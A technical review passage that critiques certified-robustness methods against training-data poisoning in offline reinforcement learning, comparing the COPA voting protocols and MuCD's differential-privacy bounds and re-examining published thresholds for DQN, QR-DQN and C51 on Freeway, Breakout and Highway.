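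Under TPARL, Wu and colleagues' rule admits an action if, for each rival separately, the K most useful captures would put the action ahead of that rival. These captures may differ from rival to rival, whereas an attacker has to beat all the rivals with the same ones.

For example, suppose three subpolicies vote over a window of two states. The first votes for action 1 twice, the second votes for action 2 twice, and the third votes once for each. Actions 1 and 2 have three votes each, and action 3 has none. Capturing the first subpolicy would put action 3 ahead of action 1 by 2 votes to 1, and capturing the second would put it ahead of action 2 by the same score, so the rule admits action 3 at size 1. But no single capture makes action 3 win. If the first subpolicy is captured, action 2 still has three votes and wins. If the second is captured, action 1 still has three votes and wins. Capturing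 the third leaves all three actions tied at two votes, and action 1 wins the tie.

Finding the smallest valid set for TPARL is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Wu and colleagues prove this using the set cover problem, which asks whether some K sets from a given collection together contain every element. In their construction, each element becomes a rival action, and each set becomes a subpolicy that votes for each of its elements at some point in the window. Additional subpolicies equalize the rivals' vote totals, so that the target action wins only if every rival loses at least one vote. The attacker must then find K subpolicies that together cover all the rivals. PARL avoids this difficulty because each subpolicy casts only one vote in a state, so capturing it can take a vote from only one rival.

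Wu and colleagues regard this hardness as a sign of TPARL's robustness, since an attacker who wants a particular action would face the same problem. This is weak protection, because an NP-complete problem can have many easy cases and an attacker needs only one set of captures that works.

The hardness may not matter for the certificates either. The number of actions in the proof grows with the set cover problem, while the games have only three or four actions. With a fixed number of actions, a program could process the subpolicies one at a time and tabulate how many votes each rival can lose for a given number of captures. In Freeway, with a window of four states and ten captures, each of the two rivals can lose between 0 and 40 votes, so the table needs fewer than 20,000 entries. Computing an exact set for TPARL therefore looks feasible in these games, and it would remove one source of looseness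 from the comparison.

For DPARL, the possible action set contains the original action, any action that could win in the original window, and any action that could win after a change of window. It is an open question whether the smallest valid set can be computed in polynomial time. The published rule is also one unit of poisoning size looser than necessary. When L captures are provably too few to bring in an action by changing the window, the rule should admit that action only from size L + 1, but it does so from size L. For example, with the six subpolicies in the previous section, DPARL's threshold is 1, so one capture provably leaves the action unchanged, yet the possible action set at size 1 contains the rival action.

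This gap between thresholds and action sets, which PARL and TPARL do not have, can make DPARL's reward bound fall one poisoning size too early. The effect matters most where thresholds are only 1 or 2. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for DPARL sometimes having lower reward bounds than TPARL: attackers can manipulate DPARL's choice of window, and its bound is looser. As with the thresholds, the bounds alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

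### Tight in each state, loose over an episode

Wu and colleagues describe the reward certificate for PARL as tight, but their theorem covers only one state at a time. It shows that for every action in A(K), some attack of size K makes the policy take that action in that state, given a learning algorithm chosen for the purpose. The search combines actions from many states, and there may be no single attack that produces all of them.

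Suppose three subpolicies vote between two actions, and the search passes through three states in a row. In each state the vote is 2 to 1, with a different subpolicy in the minority each time. One capture can reverse the vote in any one of these states, so at size 1 the search includes the trajectory on which all three actions change. But capturing a subpolicy has no effect in the state where it already votes for the losing action, so one capture can change at most two of the three actions. If only the trajectory with three changes ends with a reward of zero, L(1) is zero even though no attack of size 1 can reduce the reward to zero.

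Now suppose the same subpolicy is in the minority in all three states. Capturing either of the others changes every action, and the bound is exact. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so the search returns the same bound. It could distinguish the cases by tracking the captured subpolicies along each branch, but this would take more computation. Without that, the reward bound is too low for an algorithm whose subpolicies make unrelated mistakes, relative to one whose mistakes always come from the same few subpolicies. This happens even within PARL, the protocol with the strongest theoretical result.

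### What the search excludes from a benchmark

COPA-SEARCH requires a single starting state and only one possible next state for each action in a given state. This excludes traffic simulators in which other drivers behave randomly, Atari games set to repeat the player's last action at random, and any score averaged over different starting states. A bound from a single starting state may also favour an algorithm that does well from that state. A study could repeat the search from several starting states, but each would require more computation.

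Wu and colleagues suggest extending the search to random environments by taking the same action in the same state many times and branching on each likely outcome. The bound would then hold only with high probability, and the search tree would grow much faster. With two outcomes per action, a 30-step episode has about a billion possible trajectories, even without the branches that poisoning adds.

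The search also needs a simulator that can return to a stored state and try other actions there, including harmful ones. Without an accurate simulator, a developer can still compute PARL thresholds for recorded states, but not a reward bound.

Actions must be discrete, because the certificates count how many subpolicies choose the same action. In continuous control, an action is a list of numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints, and fifty subpolicies would almost never choose exactly the same list. Rounding doesn't help much, because even five levels for each of six joints would give 15,625 possible actions, and the votes would be spread thinly among them. The search therefore can't be used for tasks like the simulated running task on which Liu and colleagues test IQL, so it can't compare algorithms designed for continuous control.

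The horizon has to be short because the tree can grow exponentially with it. If all three Freeway actions were possible at every step, 400 steps would give about 10¹⁹¹ trajectories. The actual number depends on how often the subpolicies disagree. If every path had twenty states with two possible actions and only one possible action at every other state, the tree would have about a million leaves. Wu and colleagues note that computing a deterministic worst-case guarantee without assumptions about the environment may require exploring every possible state.

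Wu and colleagues certify rewards over at most 400 steps, while full Atari episodes can last tens of thousands. They argue that short trajectories are enough to compare the relative robustness of algorithms, and that a common length makes the comparison fair. A common length does put the totals on the same scale, but the comparison leaves out any damage that appears later in the game. A short run may also contain only two or three points to win, so the bound has only three or four possible values and algorithms often tie.

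The search tree also grows with the poisoning size, and it starts growing at smaller sizes when an algorithm's subpolicies disagree more. With the same computing budget, the search may therefore finish only the small sizes for a fragile algorithm but many more for a stable one. A comparison should report the size at which each search stopped, because a missing bound at a large size does not mean the bound is zero.

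Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the same growth by following a single trajectory. At each step they take the possible action with the lowest score under the policy, so the running time grows linearly with the horizon. The result is an estimate, not a certificate, because another trajectory may have a lower reward. In the three-step example, this greedy search would miss the reward of 1, which comes from going right twice and then left, if one of those actions scored higher than another possible action at the same step.

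## Proofs from differentially private training, and whether the certificates share a unit

MuCD, the framework of Liu and colleagues, bounds the reward without COPA's search through possible trajectories. It adds random noise during training so that poisoning can provably change the average outcome only by a limited factor. The proof uses differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset.

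### Noise that hides a record

Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have a certain disease. Anyone who knows every patient's diagnosis but one can work out the last by subtraction. If the hospital adds random noise to the count, a published figure of 41 is almost as likely to come from a true count of 40 as from 41, so subtraction no longer reveals the last diagnosis.

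Differential privacy makes "almost as likely" precise. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one change and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[ M(D) in S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) in S ] + δ.

A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together, and δ is a small allowance for rare outcomes whose probability ratio exceeds e^ε. In offline reinforcement learning, M is the training procedure and its output is a policy. Suppose training on clean data has a 60% chance of producing a policy that gets the chicken across the road. If ε is 0.05 and δ is negligible, training on the same data with one poisoned change still has at least a 57% chance, since 0.6 / e^0.05 is 0.571.

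Anything computed from the policy without going back to the data has the same guarantee as the policy itself. That includes the action in a given state and the reward from an episode, so one privacy proof can support both kinds of certificate. Wang and colleagues point out that privacy protects the people who provide data, while a poisoning defence protects those who train on it, but both require a model that depends little on any single sample.

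The privacy guarantee weakens with each change an attacker makes to the dataset. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the standard result that r changes multiply ε by r and δ by (e^(rε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00008 for one change, ten changes give ε = 0.5 and δ of about 0.001.

### How MuCD trains

A neural network learns from a sample by computing a gradient, the direction in which to move its weights to reduce the error on that sample. To limit the influence of single transitions, MuCD uses the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism, which repeats three steps:

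1. Put each transition into the current batch with a small probability q.
2. Compute a gradient for each transition in the batch, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and update the weights.

The shortening, called clipping, gives a forged transition with an enormous reward no more influence than one with a moderately large reward. The noise hides most of the remaining influence, and a small q keeps the forged transition out of most batches. But every update adds to the total ε, so an algorithm that learns in fewer updates can get a better certificate at the same noise level, even if it is no more resistant to poisoning.

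MuCD limits the influence of whole trajectories by adapting DP-FedAvg, a method for training across many users' devices. For each sampled trajectory, it copies the current network, trains the copy on that trajectory alone, and clips the total change in the weights. It then averages these changes and adds noise. Clipping puts the same limit on a forged trajectory's influence on an update whether the trajectory has 20 steps or 2,000.

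The two methods correspond to two kinds of attack. In *trajectory-level poisoning*, the attacker interferes during data collection. Changing one action can alter every later state in the episode, so Liu and colleagues count the whole trajectory as one change. In *transition-level poisoning*, the attacker edits stored records without affecting later ones, so each altered transition counts as one change.

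Certified numbers of transitions and trajectories have no fixed conversion. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 2 million transitions in 976 trajectories, or about 2,050 per trajectory. A certificate for ten trajectories covers some 20,000 edited transitions if they all lie within ten trajectories, but it guarantees nothing for eleven edits in eleven different trajectories. A certificate for 1,000 transitions does not cover replacing even one trajectory of average length. The certificates also apply to different policies, because each level needs its own training method. Liu and colleagues leave a single method for both levels to future work.

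MuCD repeats the training with fresh noise to produce many *policy instances*, 50 in the experiments. Each instance can train on the whole dataset, so a forged trajectory may affect all 50, whereas in COPA it can affect only one subpolicy. MuCD's protection comes from the noise, and the instances are used to estimate how the noisy training procedure behaves on average.

### The bound on expected reward

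Let X be the cumulative reward of a policy trained on the clean data D, and suppose it always lies between 0 and b. The mean of such a quantity is the area under the curve of Pr[X > t] as t runs from 0 to b. If X′ is the reward after poisoning, differential privacy gives, for every t,

Pr[X > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X′ > t] + δ.

Adding this up over the range from 0 to b turns the probabilities into means and δ into bδ, so J(π) ≤ e^ε · J(π′) + bδ. Rearranging gives the certificate:

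J(π′) ≥ e^(−ε) · ( J(π) − bδ ).

With J = 16, b = 30, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the allowance bδ is 0.03 and e^(−0.5) is 0.607, so the poisoned policy's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least about 9.7. If each change adds 0.05 to ε, as above, this is the bound for ten changes. For fourteen changes the bound is 7.9, just under half of the clean reward. The proof requires no search and assumes nothing about the environment except that rewards are bounded.

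For given values of ε, δ and b, the learning algorithm affects the bound only through J. If DQN and C51 train with the same noise, sampling rate and number of updates, they have the same ε and δ, so ranking them by this bound is the same as ranking them by the reward they earn after noisy training on clean data. The ranking measures how well each algorithm learns despite the noise, and doesn't reflect any additional difference in how well they resist forged data.

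The noise level has a role similar to the number of partitions in COPA. Suppose extra noise halves ε to 0.25 and lowers the clean reward J from 16 to 14. The bound at ten changes still rises from 9.7 to 10.9. The ranking of two algorithms with different noise levels can therefore depend on the poisoning size at which a study compares them.

The bound also depends on the lowest possible score. Suppose the game gave every player ten extra points, so that scores ran from 10 to 40 and the same policy averaged 26. The formula would then guarantee 15.7 points, which is only 5.7 above the minimum, compared with 9.7 above the minimum under the original scoring. A statement such as "the policy keeps half its reward" therefore means different things in environments with different lowest scores.

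The formula is weak for policies that score close to the maximum. The same argument also applies to the points that the policy misses, b − J, which can grow by at most a factor of e^ε, plus the allowance. A policy that averages 28 out of 30 misses 2 points, and with ε = 0.5 it would miss at most about 3.3 after poisoning. This guarantees 26.7 points, while the published formula guarantees 17.0. Both bounds hold, so the larger one can be used as the certificate.

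For rewards that can be negative, Liu and colleagues bound the gains and losses separately. Gains can shrink and losses can grow by a factor of e^ε. If a policy gains 10 points on average and loses 4, its mean is 6, but with ε = 0.5 the guaranteed mean is about −0.5.

Their main results use a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which measures the distance between two distributions of outcomes with an average of order α instead of a worst-case ratio. It gives a more accurate total over thousands of updates, and the reward bound becomes

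J(π′) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(π) · ( J(π) / b )^(1/(α − 1)).

The assumed maximum b matters more here. With J = 16, ε = 0.5 and α = 10, raising b from 30 to 60 lowers the bound from 9.0 to 8.4. A fair comparison has to use the same b for every algorithm and report it.

### Ten returns from each of fifty instances

The value of J is an average over all possible noise, so the developer has to estimate it by playing episodes. Liu and colleagues use 500 returns (cumulative rewards of single episodes) and an inequality about distribution functions. The distribution function gives, for each value, the probability of a return at or below it. With 500 independent returns, the observed function lies within

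√( ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 500) ) ≈ 0.087

of the true one everywhere, with 99.9% confidence. The 0.001 in this formula is the chance of a sampling error and has nothing to do with the δ of differential privacy, although the paper uses the same letter for both.

If returns can be anything from 0 to 30, a margin of 0.087 can lower the estimated mean by up to 2.6 points. An observed average of 16 then proves only that J is at least 13.4, and the guarantee after ten changes falls from 9.7 to 8.1. The printed formula moves the distribution function the other way, which would raise the estimate to 18.6. This is probably a misprint, since the text requires a lower bound.

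The 500 returns come from fifty instances that play ten episodes each, and they are independent only if all the instances have the same distribution of returns. Each instance plays its ten episodes with the same weights, so if its training went badly, all ten returns will tend to be poor. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the ten returns would be identical, and the developer would have only fifty observations. The margin would then be 0.276, the lower bound on J would be 7.7, and the guarantee would fall to 4.7.

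In a random environment where the instances perform alike, the ten returns carry more information. The margin of 0.087 may then be nearly right, but the inequality does not prove it. Running more episodes with the same instances would not solve the problem. To get the full benefit of 500 returns, a developer has to train 500 instances and run one episode with each.

### The action certificate

In each state, MuCD takes the action that most instances choose. Let p₁ be the probability that a newly trained instance chooses this action and p₂ the highest such probability among the other actions. Poisoning can lower p₁ and raise p₂, but only within the limits of differential privacy, so the action stays the same if

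e^(−ε) · ( p₁ − δ ) > e^ε · p₂ + δ.

Liu and colleagues search for the largest number of changes that satisfies this test, and that number is the tolerable poisoning threshold.

The fifty instances give only estimates of p₁ and p₂, so the test uses a lower limit for p₁ and an upper limit for p₂. In a game with three actions, even if all fifty instances agree, these limits are 0.852 and 0.148 at 99.9% confidence. With a negligible δ, the test then fails once ε reaches 0.875. If each change adds 0.05 to ε, no action can have a threshold above 17. With 500 unanimous instances, the highest possible threshold rises to 41. Using more instances can therefore raise this maximum without changing the learning algorithm, as can using more subpolicies in COPA.

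Part of this limit comes from the test. The probability of choosing any other action, at most 0.148 here, can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, and the original action keeps its majority as long as that probability stays below one half. This gives a threshold of 24 instead of 17 from the same fifty votes. The two tests give nearly the same result when the vote is close, so the published test underestimates an algorithm's robustness most when its instances strongly agree.

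The confidence level applies to each state separately, so the chance of an error accumulates over an episode, as it does with Bagging.

MuCD's two certificates also apply to different policies. The action certificate covers the majority vote, while the reward certificate covers the average reward of single instances. A high average does not guarantee that the vote earns a high reward. Certifying the vote's reward would require a much larger total ε, because the vote depends on all fifty instances and each one's ε would count towards the total. In COPA, both certificates apply to the voting policy that the developer deploys.

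### A common form for the two votes

The same test applies to COPA's vote. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats partition voting as a random procedure that picks one of N parts and uses the model trained on it. If an attacker changes R parts, the chance of picking a changed one is R/N, so the procedure is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = R/N.

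In the earlier example, 32 of fifty subpolicies vote to go forward and 12 to wait. The shares are 0.64 and 0.24, and the test becomes

0.64 − R/50 > 0.24 + R/50,

which holds for every R below 10. At R = 10 the vote is tied, so the threshold is 9 or 10 depending on the tie-break order, exactly as in PARL.

This also explains why COPA's guarantee is certain and MuCD's is only probable. In COPA, the imagined random pick is made from only the fifty subpolicies, so the share of 0.64 is exact. MuCD's fifty instances are a sample from an unlimited number of possible training runs, so any share computed from them is an estimate.

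### What one change covers

COPA counts a replaced trajectory as two changes, while Liu and colleagues count it as one. Their appendix uses the same count to define privacy, so by that definition ε covers a replacement. However, they take the value of ε from the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism, whose standard analysis compares a dataset with the same dataset plus one record. They also explain ε in terms of a participant joining a dataset.

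Inserting a record adds one clipped gradient to the sum and can move it by at most C, while replacing a record removes one gradient and adds another, which can move the sum by up to 2C. The ε for one insertion is therefore too small for one replacement, unless the developer doubles the noise or does a separate calculation. It is safer to read MuCD's thresholds as counting insertions and removals, with each replacement counting as two.

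On that reading, the two frameworks share a unit: a threshold of 20 in either covers 20 inserted trajectories or 10 replaced ones. If Liu and colleagues instead used an accounting for replacements, their threshold of 20 would cover 20 replaced trajectories, the same as a COPA threshold of 40. Without knowing which accounting a comparison used, readers could misjudge one method's threshold relative to the other's by a factor of two.

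Extending the guarantee from one change to several raises another doubt. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) certified classifiers with the same mechanism and reported guarantees more than twice as large as those of earlier methods. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* corrects a theorem that appears to come from that work. The theorem accounted for the greater chance that a batch contains poisoned records as their number, r, grows, but it assumed that together they could move the sum of gradients by no more than one record could. If all r records fall into one batch, they can move the sum by up to rC.

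MuCD cites the 2023 work for its guarantee over r changes but does not print the formula, so it is unclear whether its thresholds contain the error. The error would probably matter little for transitions, because if the attacker has changed 150 of 2 million, a batch of 32 contains 0.0024 poisoned ones on average, and two rarely occur together. But if the attacker has changed 100 of Freeway's 976 trajectories, a batch of 32 contains about three poisoned ones on average, and the theorem would allow for only one. The trajectory-level thresholds are therefore more doubtful, and they are the only ones that can be compared with COPA's.

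### Which numbers can share a column

| | COPA | MuCD |
|---|---|---|
| Source of protection | Each inserted or removed trajectory affects one subpolicy | Clipping and noise limit the effect of each record on every instance |
| Certainty | Certain, if training is deterministic | 99.9% for each certificate, if the returns or votes are independent |
| Action threshold | Changes that cannot alter the subpolicies' vote in a state | Changes that cannot alter the majority choice of instances in a state |
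| Reward bound | Lowest total reward of the voting policy in one episode | Expected reward of a single instance, averaged over training noise and episodes |
| Environments | Deterministic with a fixed start for reward bounds, any for action thresholds | Deterministic or stochastic |
| Actions | Discrete | Discrete for action thresholds, discrete or continuous for reward bounds |
| What is counted | Trajectories | Trajectories or transitions, depending on the training method |
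| Inserted or removed trajectory | 1 | 1 |
| Replaced trajectory | 2 | 1 by definition, 2 if the accounting covers only insertions and removals |

Trajectory-level action thresholds from the two frameworks can go in one column once both count insertions and removals. For replacement attacks, the developer should halve COPA's thresholds, and also MuCD's unless its accounting covers replacements directly. The developer should label MuCD's entries as holding with 99.9% confidence. An average threshold depends on which states the policy visits, so the comparison is fairer if both policies are certified on the same list of recorded states.

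Transition-level thresholds need their own column. COPA doesn't certify these directly, but its threshold of K trajectories also covers K/2 edited transitions, because each edit replaces at most one trajectory, which counts as one removal and one addition.

The reward bounds from COPA and MuCD cannot be converted into equivalent quantities. COPA bounds the worst total reward in one short episode, while MuCD bounds an average. If a policy earns 20 points after half of all training runs and nothing after the other half, its expected reward is 10, but a developer who deploys one instance may get nothing. The two bounds can be reported together as measures of different things if the environment, starting state and horizon are the same and MuCD's discount factor is set to 1, since COPA does not discount later rewards.

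Percentages of poisoned data are comparable only if both methods trained on the same dataset. Ten trajectories are 1% of the 976 in Liu and colleagues' Freeway data, but 0.008% of the 121,892 that Wu and colleagues used for the same game.

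## The COPA comparison of three algorithms in three environments

Comparing results within COPA avoids the mismatch of units between COPA and MuCD, because every threshold counts inserted and removed trajectories in the same way. Wu and colleagues concluded that QR-DQN and C51 are more robust than DQN, that voting over several states helps in Freeway but usually not in Breakout or Highway, that more partitions give more robustness, and that Freeway is the most robust environment. Their published averages provide good support for the conclusion about voting. The conclusion about algorithms holds only in some settings, and most of the gain from more partitions comes from the higher maximum possible threshold.

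### Training, episodes and runs

Wu and colleagues trained subpolicies with all three algorithms and combined them with all three protocols. In the certified comparisons, TPARL uses a window of four states and DPARL a window of up to five. The number of partitions and the episode length depend on the environment.

| Environment | Trajectories in the dataset | Partitions | Maximum steps for action thresholds | Steps for reward bounds |
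|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 121,892 | 30 and 50 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Breakout | 209,049 | 30 and 50 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Highway | not reported | 30, 50 and 100 | 30 | 30 |

To certify actions, COPA ran the combined policy for one episode, calculated the threshold at every step, and repeated this 20 times with different randomness in the environment. It does not mention retraining the subpolicies between runs. The reported standard deviations therefore describe how much the results vary between episodes for a single set of subpolicies. Retraining the subpolicies could give averages well outside that range.

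Each subpolicy had the same training budget regardless of the number of partitions. The budget was 50 epochs of 1 million randomly drawn samples for the Atari games, and 3,000 epochs of 1,000 samples for Highway. Wu and colleagues also trained a single DQN policy on each whole dataset with the same budget. If the Freeway trajectories are about as long as those of Liu and colleagues (2,050 transitions each), one fiftieth of the dataset holds about 5 million transitions, and training draws each transition about ten times. The whole dataset would hold about 250 million transitions, so the single policy would be trained on at most a fifth of them.

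This may be why splitting the Freeway data lowers the score so little. The single policy averages 12.00 points, and the vote of fifty DQN subpolicies averages 10.95 under PARL, 11.65 under TPARL and 11.90 under DPARL. In Breakout, the single policy averages 97.60 points and the PARL vote of fifty averages 60.25. But the single policy's scores have a standard deviation of 117.28, so 20 runs are too few to show that splitting the data caused the difference.

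Wu and colleagues' training curves for five DQN subpolicies in each environment show two other influences on the thresholds. In Freeway, most subpolicies learn more slowly than the single policy but end up at a similar level, while a few fail to learn at all. A failed subpolicy that votes for the runner-up instead of the winner lowers the PARL threshold by 1, just as it would if an attacker already controlled it. In Breakout, every curve still fluctuates strongly after 50 epochs. Longer training might remove some of the disagreement between subpolicies there, so the low Breakout thresholds may partly reflect when training stopped.

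Wu and colleagues publish the results on an online leaderboard, which shows certificates for the three environments under both criteria and sets the protocols and algorithms side by side. The site describes only environments and protocols from the 2022 paper and gives no date for its last update. Their code repository has five commits and no releases. Neither shows any sign of entries added since 2022, though the missing date leaves this uncertain. The leaderboard appears to be more an archive of one paper's results than an ongoing contest where other researchers submit algorithms.

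### Average thresholds beside clean reward

The table below gives the average threshold followed by the average clean reward in brackets, which the paper reports in separate tables. It leaves out Highway with 100 partitions because Wu and colleagues give neither average for it.

| Environment, partitions | Algorithm | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, 30 | DQN | 9.90 (10.90) | 10.21 (12.00) | 10.30 (11.45) |
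| | QR-DQN | 9.87 (11.60) | 10.11 (11.80) | 10.16 (12.10) |
| | C51 | 9.57 (11.20) | 9.83 (11.40) | 10.11 (12.40) |
| Freeway, 50 | DQN | 16.78 (10.95) | 17.16 (11.65) | 16.88 (11.90) |
| | QR-DQN | 16.79 (11.50) | 17.31 (12.80) | 17.03 (11.90) |
| | C51 | 16.82 (11.70) | 17.08 (11.50) | 17.61 (11.95) |
| Breakout, 30 | DQN | 1.08 (58.65) | 1.28 (13.50) | 0.85 (36.00) |
| | QR-DQN | 1.38 (76.50) | 1.33 (19.05) | 1.18 (42.05) |
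| | C51 | 1.10 (51.80) | 1.42 (13.55) | 0.93 (34.75) |
| Breakout, 50 | DQN | 2.07 (60.25) | 1.92 (14.95) | 1.55 (45.00) |
| | QR-DQN | 2.12 (62.80) | 1.93 (17.30) | 1.71 (41.00) |
| | C51 | 2.43 (60.55) | 2.37 (19.65) | 1.90 (39.90) |
| Highway, 30 | DQN | 4.38 (28.07) | 2.99 (12.69) | 3.75 (23.55) |
| | QR-DQN | 4.18 (28.52) | 3.35 (12.77) | 2.84 (23.11) |
| | C51 | 4.97 (28.86) | 4.31 (9.36) | 4.12 (21.51) |
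| Highway, 50 | DQN | 7.16 (29.05) | 6.27 (13.43) | 6.32 (22.51) |
| | QR-DQN | 6.52 (27.64) | 5.02 (14.13) | 4.61 (23.49) |
| | C51 | 7.95 (27.44) | 6.55 (10.61) | 6.69 (19.94) |

Wu and colleagues write that QR-DQN and C51 "consistently outperform the baseline DQN" on action stability. They base this on histograms of the stability ratio with 50 partitions, and add that the full results, including the averages, lead to similar conclusions. But the averages are more mixed. C51 has a higher average threshold than DQN in 14 of the table's 18 combinations of environment, partition number and protocol, while QR-DQN does in only 10.

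The exceptions are in Freeway and Highway. With 30 partitions in Freeway, DQN has the highest average under all three protocols. In Highway, QR-DQN is below DQN in five of six comparisons, including all three with 50 partitions, where the gap under DPARL is 1.71. C51 is above DQN in all six Highway comparisons, which fits the "substantial advantage" that Wu and colleagues report for it there. The claim holds best in Breakout, where both newer algorithms are above DQN in all six comparisons.

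In Freeway with 30 partitions and PARL, DQN leads QR-DQN by 0.03, which is smaller than the uncertainty from the 20 episodes alone. It leads C51 by 0.33, about five standard errors, so more episodes with the same subpolicies would probably confirm that lead, but retraining the subpolicies might not. One extra failed subpolicy can lower a threshold by 1, while the largest gap between any two algorithms in Freeway, at either partition number and under any protocol, is 0.73. A single unlucky training run could therefore account for any of the Freeway rankings. It could also explain why C51 goes from last under DPARL with 30 partitions to first with 50.

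The same objection applies to the smaller gaps in Highway and Breakout. In Breakout with 50 partitions, QR-DQN leads DQN by 0.05 under PARL and 0.01 under TPARL. C51 leads DQN by 0.36 and 0.45 in the same two settings, on averages of about 2. With 30 partitions and a different set of subpolicies, C51's lead recurs under TPARL but is only 0.02 under PARL.

The ranking by clean reward is different again. Wu and colleagues report that QR-DQN earns the highest clean reward in most cases, but it comes first in fewer than half of the 30 comparisons in their table, which also covers TPARL with windows of two and three states. QR-DQN leads in 12, C51 in 11 and DQN in 7.

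An algorithm with both a higher threshold and a higher clean reward than DQN is better on these two measures, however a developer weighs them. QR-DQN achieves this in 8 of the 18 combinations above and C51 in 6. The two measures diverge most clearly in Highway, where C51 has the highest threshold in all six comparisons but the lowest clean reward in five. In the sixth, PARL with 30 partitions, C51 also has the highest clean reward.

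### The average and the stability ratio

The histograms and the averages come from the same thresholds, so the two can disagree only in limited ways. Because thresholds are whole numbers, the average over an episode equals the sum of the stability ratios at K = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the ceiling:

average threshold = ratio at 1 + ratio at 2 + ratio at 3 + …

In the earlier road-crossing example, the four thresholds were 9, 0, 7 and 9. The stability ratio is 3/4 for K from 1 to 7 and 1/2 for K = 8 and 9. These ratios sum to 5.25 + 1 = 6.25, which is also the average of the four thresholds.

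If one algorithm's stability ratio were at least as high as another's at every poisoning size K, its average would be at least as high too. QR-DQN has a lower average than DQN in Highway with 50 partitions, so DQN must have the higher stability ratio at some poisoning sizes, and "consistently" can be true only for part of the range. The histograms in the main text cover this setting but show only some of the thresholds.

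The order can reverse. Suppose algorithm A has a threshold of 7 at every step, while algorithm B has a threshold of 20 at 30% of steps and 1 at the rest. A has the higher average, 7.0 against 6.7. At K = 5, all of A's steps count as stable, but only 30% of B's do. At K = 10, none of A's steps count as stable, but 30% of B's still do. A histogram that begins at K = 8 would make B look better throughout.

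Real thresholds can be this uneven. Wu and colleagues report that the highest threshold in Breakout is 0.0001 of the number of trajectories, or at least 11 trajectories allowing for rounding, but the average with 50 partitions is about 2. A few states where nearly all subpolicies agree can raise the stability ratio at large K while most of the episode has almost no protection.

Which summary is better depends on what the developer needs to know. A developer who expects an attacker to insert at most three trajectories needs the stability ratio at K = 3, and how far a threshold exceeds 3 is irrelevant. The average gives a step with a threshold of 20 as much weight as four steps with thresholds of 5, even though the four steps may matter more to the developer. Anyone ranking algorithms by the stability ratio has to state the poisoning size, because the order may differ between K = 3 and K =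 15.

### Dividing by the ceiling

Wu and colleagues conclude that more partitions improve robustness, and every average in the table rises between 30 and 50 partitions. But the maximum possible average, which is half the number of partitions, also rises from 15 to 25. In Freeway, DQN under PARL averages 9.90 with 30 partitions and 16.78 with 50. If it had stayed at the same fraction of the maximum, its average would have risen to 16.50, so the higher maximum accounts for 6.60 of the 6.88 gained.

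For PARL, this fraction roughly equals the winning action's share of the vote minus the runner-up's, because the threshold is about half of the lead in votes and the ceiling is half of all votes. A value of 67% would arise if about 42 of 50 subpolicies voted for one action and 8 for another.

| PARL average as a share of the ceiling | DQN, 30 | DQN, 50 | QR-DQN, 30 | QR-DQN, 50 | C51, 30 | C51, 50 |
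|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 66% | 67% | 66% | 67% | 64% | 67% |
| Highway | 29% | 29% | 28% | 26% | 33% | 32% |
| Breakout | 7% | 8% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 10% |

The shares hardly change with the number of partitions. In Highway they fall slightly for all three algorithms, as expected if subpolicies trained on less data agree less. In Breakout the thresholds are so low that rounding distorts the shares, which appear to rise for DQN and C51. Rounding down and the allowance for ties together lower the threshold by between 0 and 1 at each step. The average reduction is about a half if the winning action comes before its rival in the tie-break order as often as after it. Adding a half back gives DQN 10.5% with 30 partitions and 10.3% with 50, so its apparent increase disappears. C51's share still rises, from 10.7% to 11.7%.

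The higher thresholds are still real protection, because an attacker has to poison more partitions to overturn the same percentage lead. The shares show that subpolicies do not agree more strongly when there are more of them, so the gain comes from dividing the data more finely. Wu and colleagues tested more partitions only in Highway, using 100 with a ceiling of 50, and there they report stability histograms but no clean rewards. The comparison therefore does not show how small partitions can get before the loss in clean reward outweighs the gain in robustness.

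The algorithm has a small effect on the share of the ceiling compared with the environment. With 50 partitions and PARL, changing the algorithm moves the share by less than one percentage point in Freeway, between one and two in Breakout and about six in Highway. Changing the environment from Breakout to Freeway moves it by nearly 60 points. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Freeway accommodates more robust policies, but the same result would appear if Freeway were a less demanding environment.

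### Temporal continuity

The effect of the protocol depends on temporal continuity, because TPARL and DPARL also use votes from earlier states. Wu and colleagues expect good actions to persist in Freeway, where traffic is similar all along the road, but not in Breakout, or in Highway, where the car must react to other vehicles.

The thresholds follow a much more regular pattern across environments than across algorithms. In Freeway, TPARL and DPARL have higher average thresholds than PARL for every algorithm and both partition numbers. In Highway, both have lower averages than PARL in every case. In Breakout, DPARL's average is always lower than PARL's, and TPARL's is higher in only two of six cases.

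In Freeway, however, the two protocols raise the average threshold by only 0.6% to 5.6% over PARL. The abstract calls the gain from temporal aggregation significant, which may be true at particular poisoning sizes, but the average gain is less than one additional trajectory.

Clean rewards for different window lengths give more direct evidence of continuity, because they don't depend on the certificates. These are the averages for DQN with 30 partitions, where a window of one state is PARL:

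| Window | 1 state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 10.90 | 11.65 | 11.25 | 12.00 |
| Highway | 28.07 | 19.16 | 16.83 | 12.69 |
| Breakout | 58.65 | 38.05 | 26.00 | 13.50 |

In Highway and Breakout, each additional state lowers the reward. Including even one earlier state reduces it by about a third. In Freeway, longer windows do no harm and seem to help a little.

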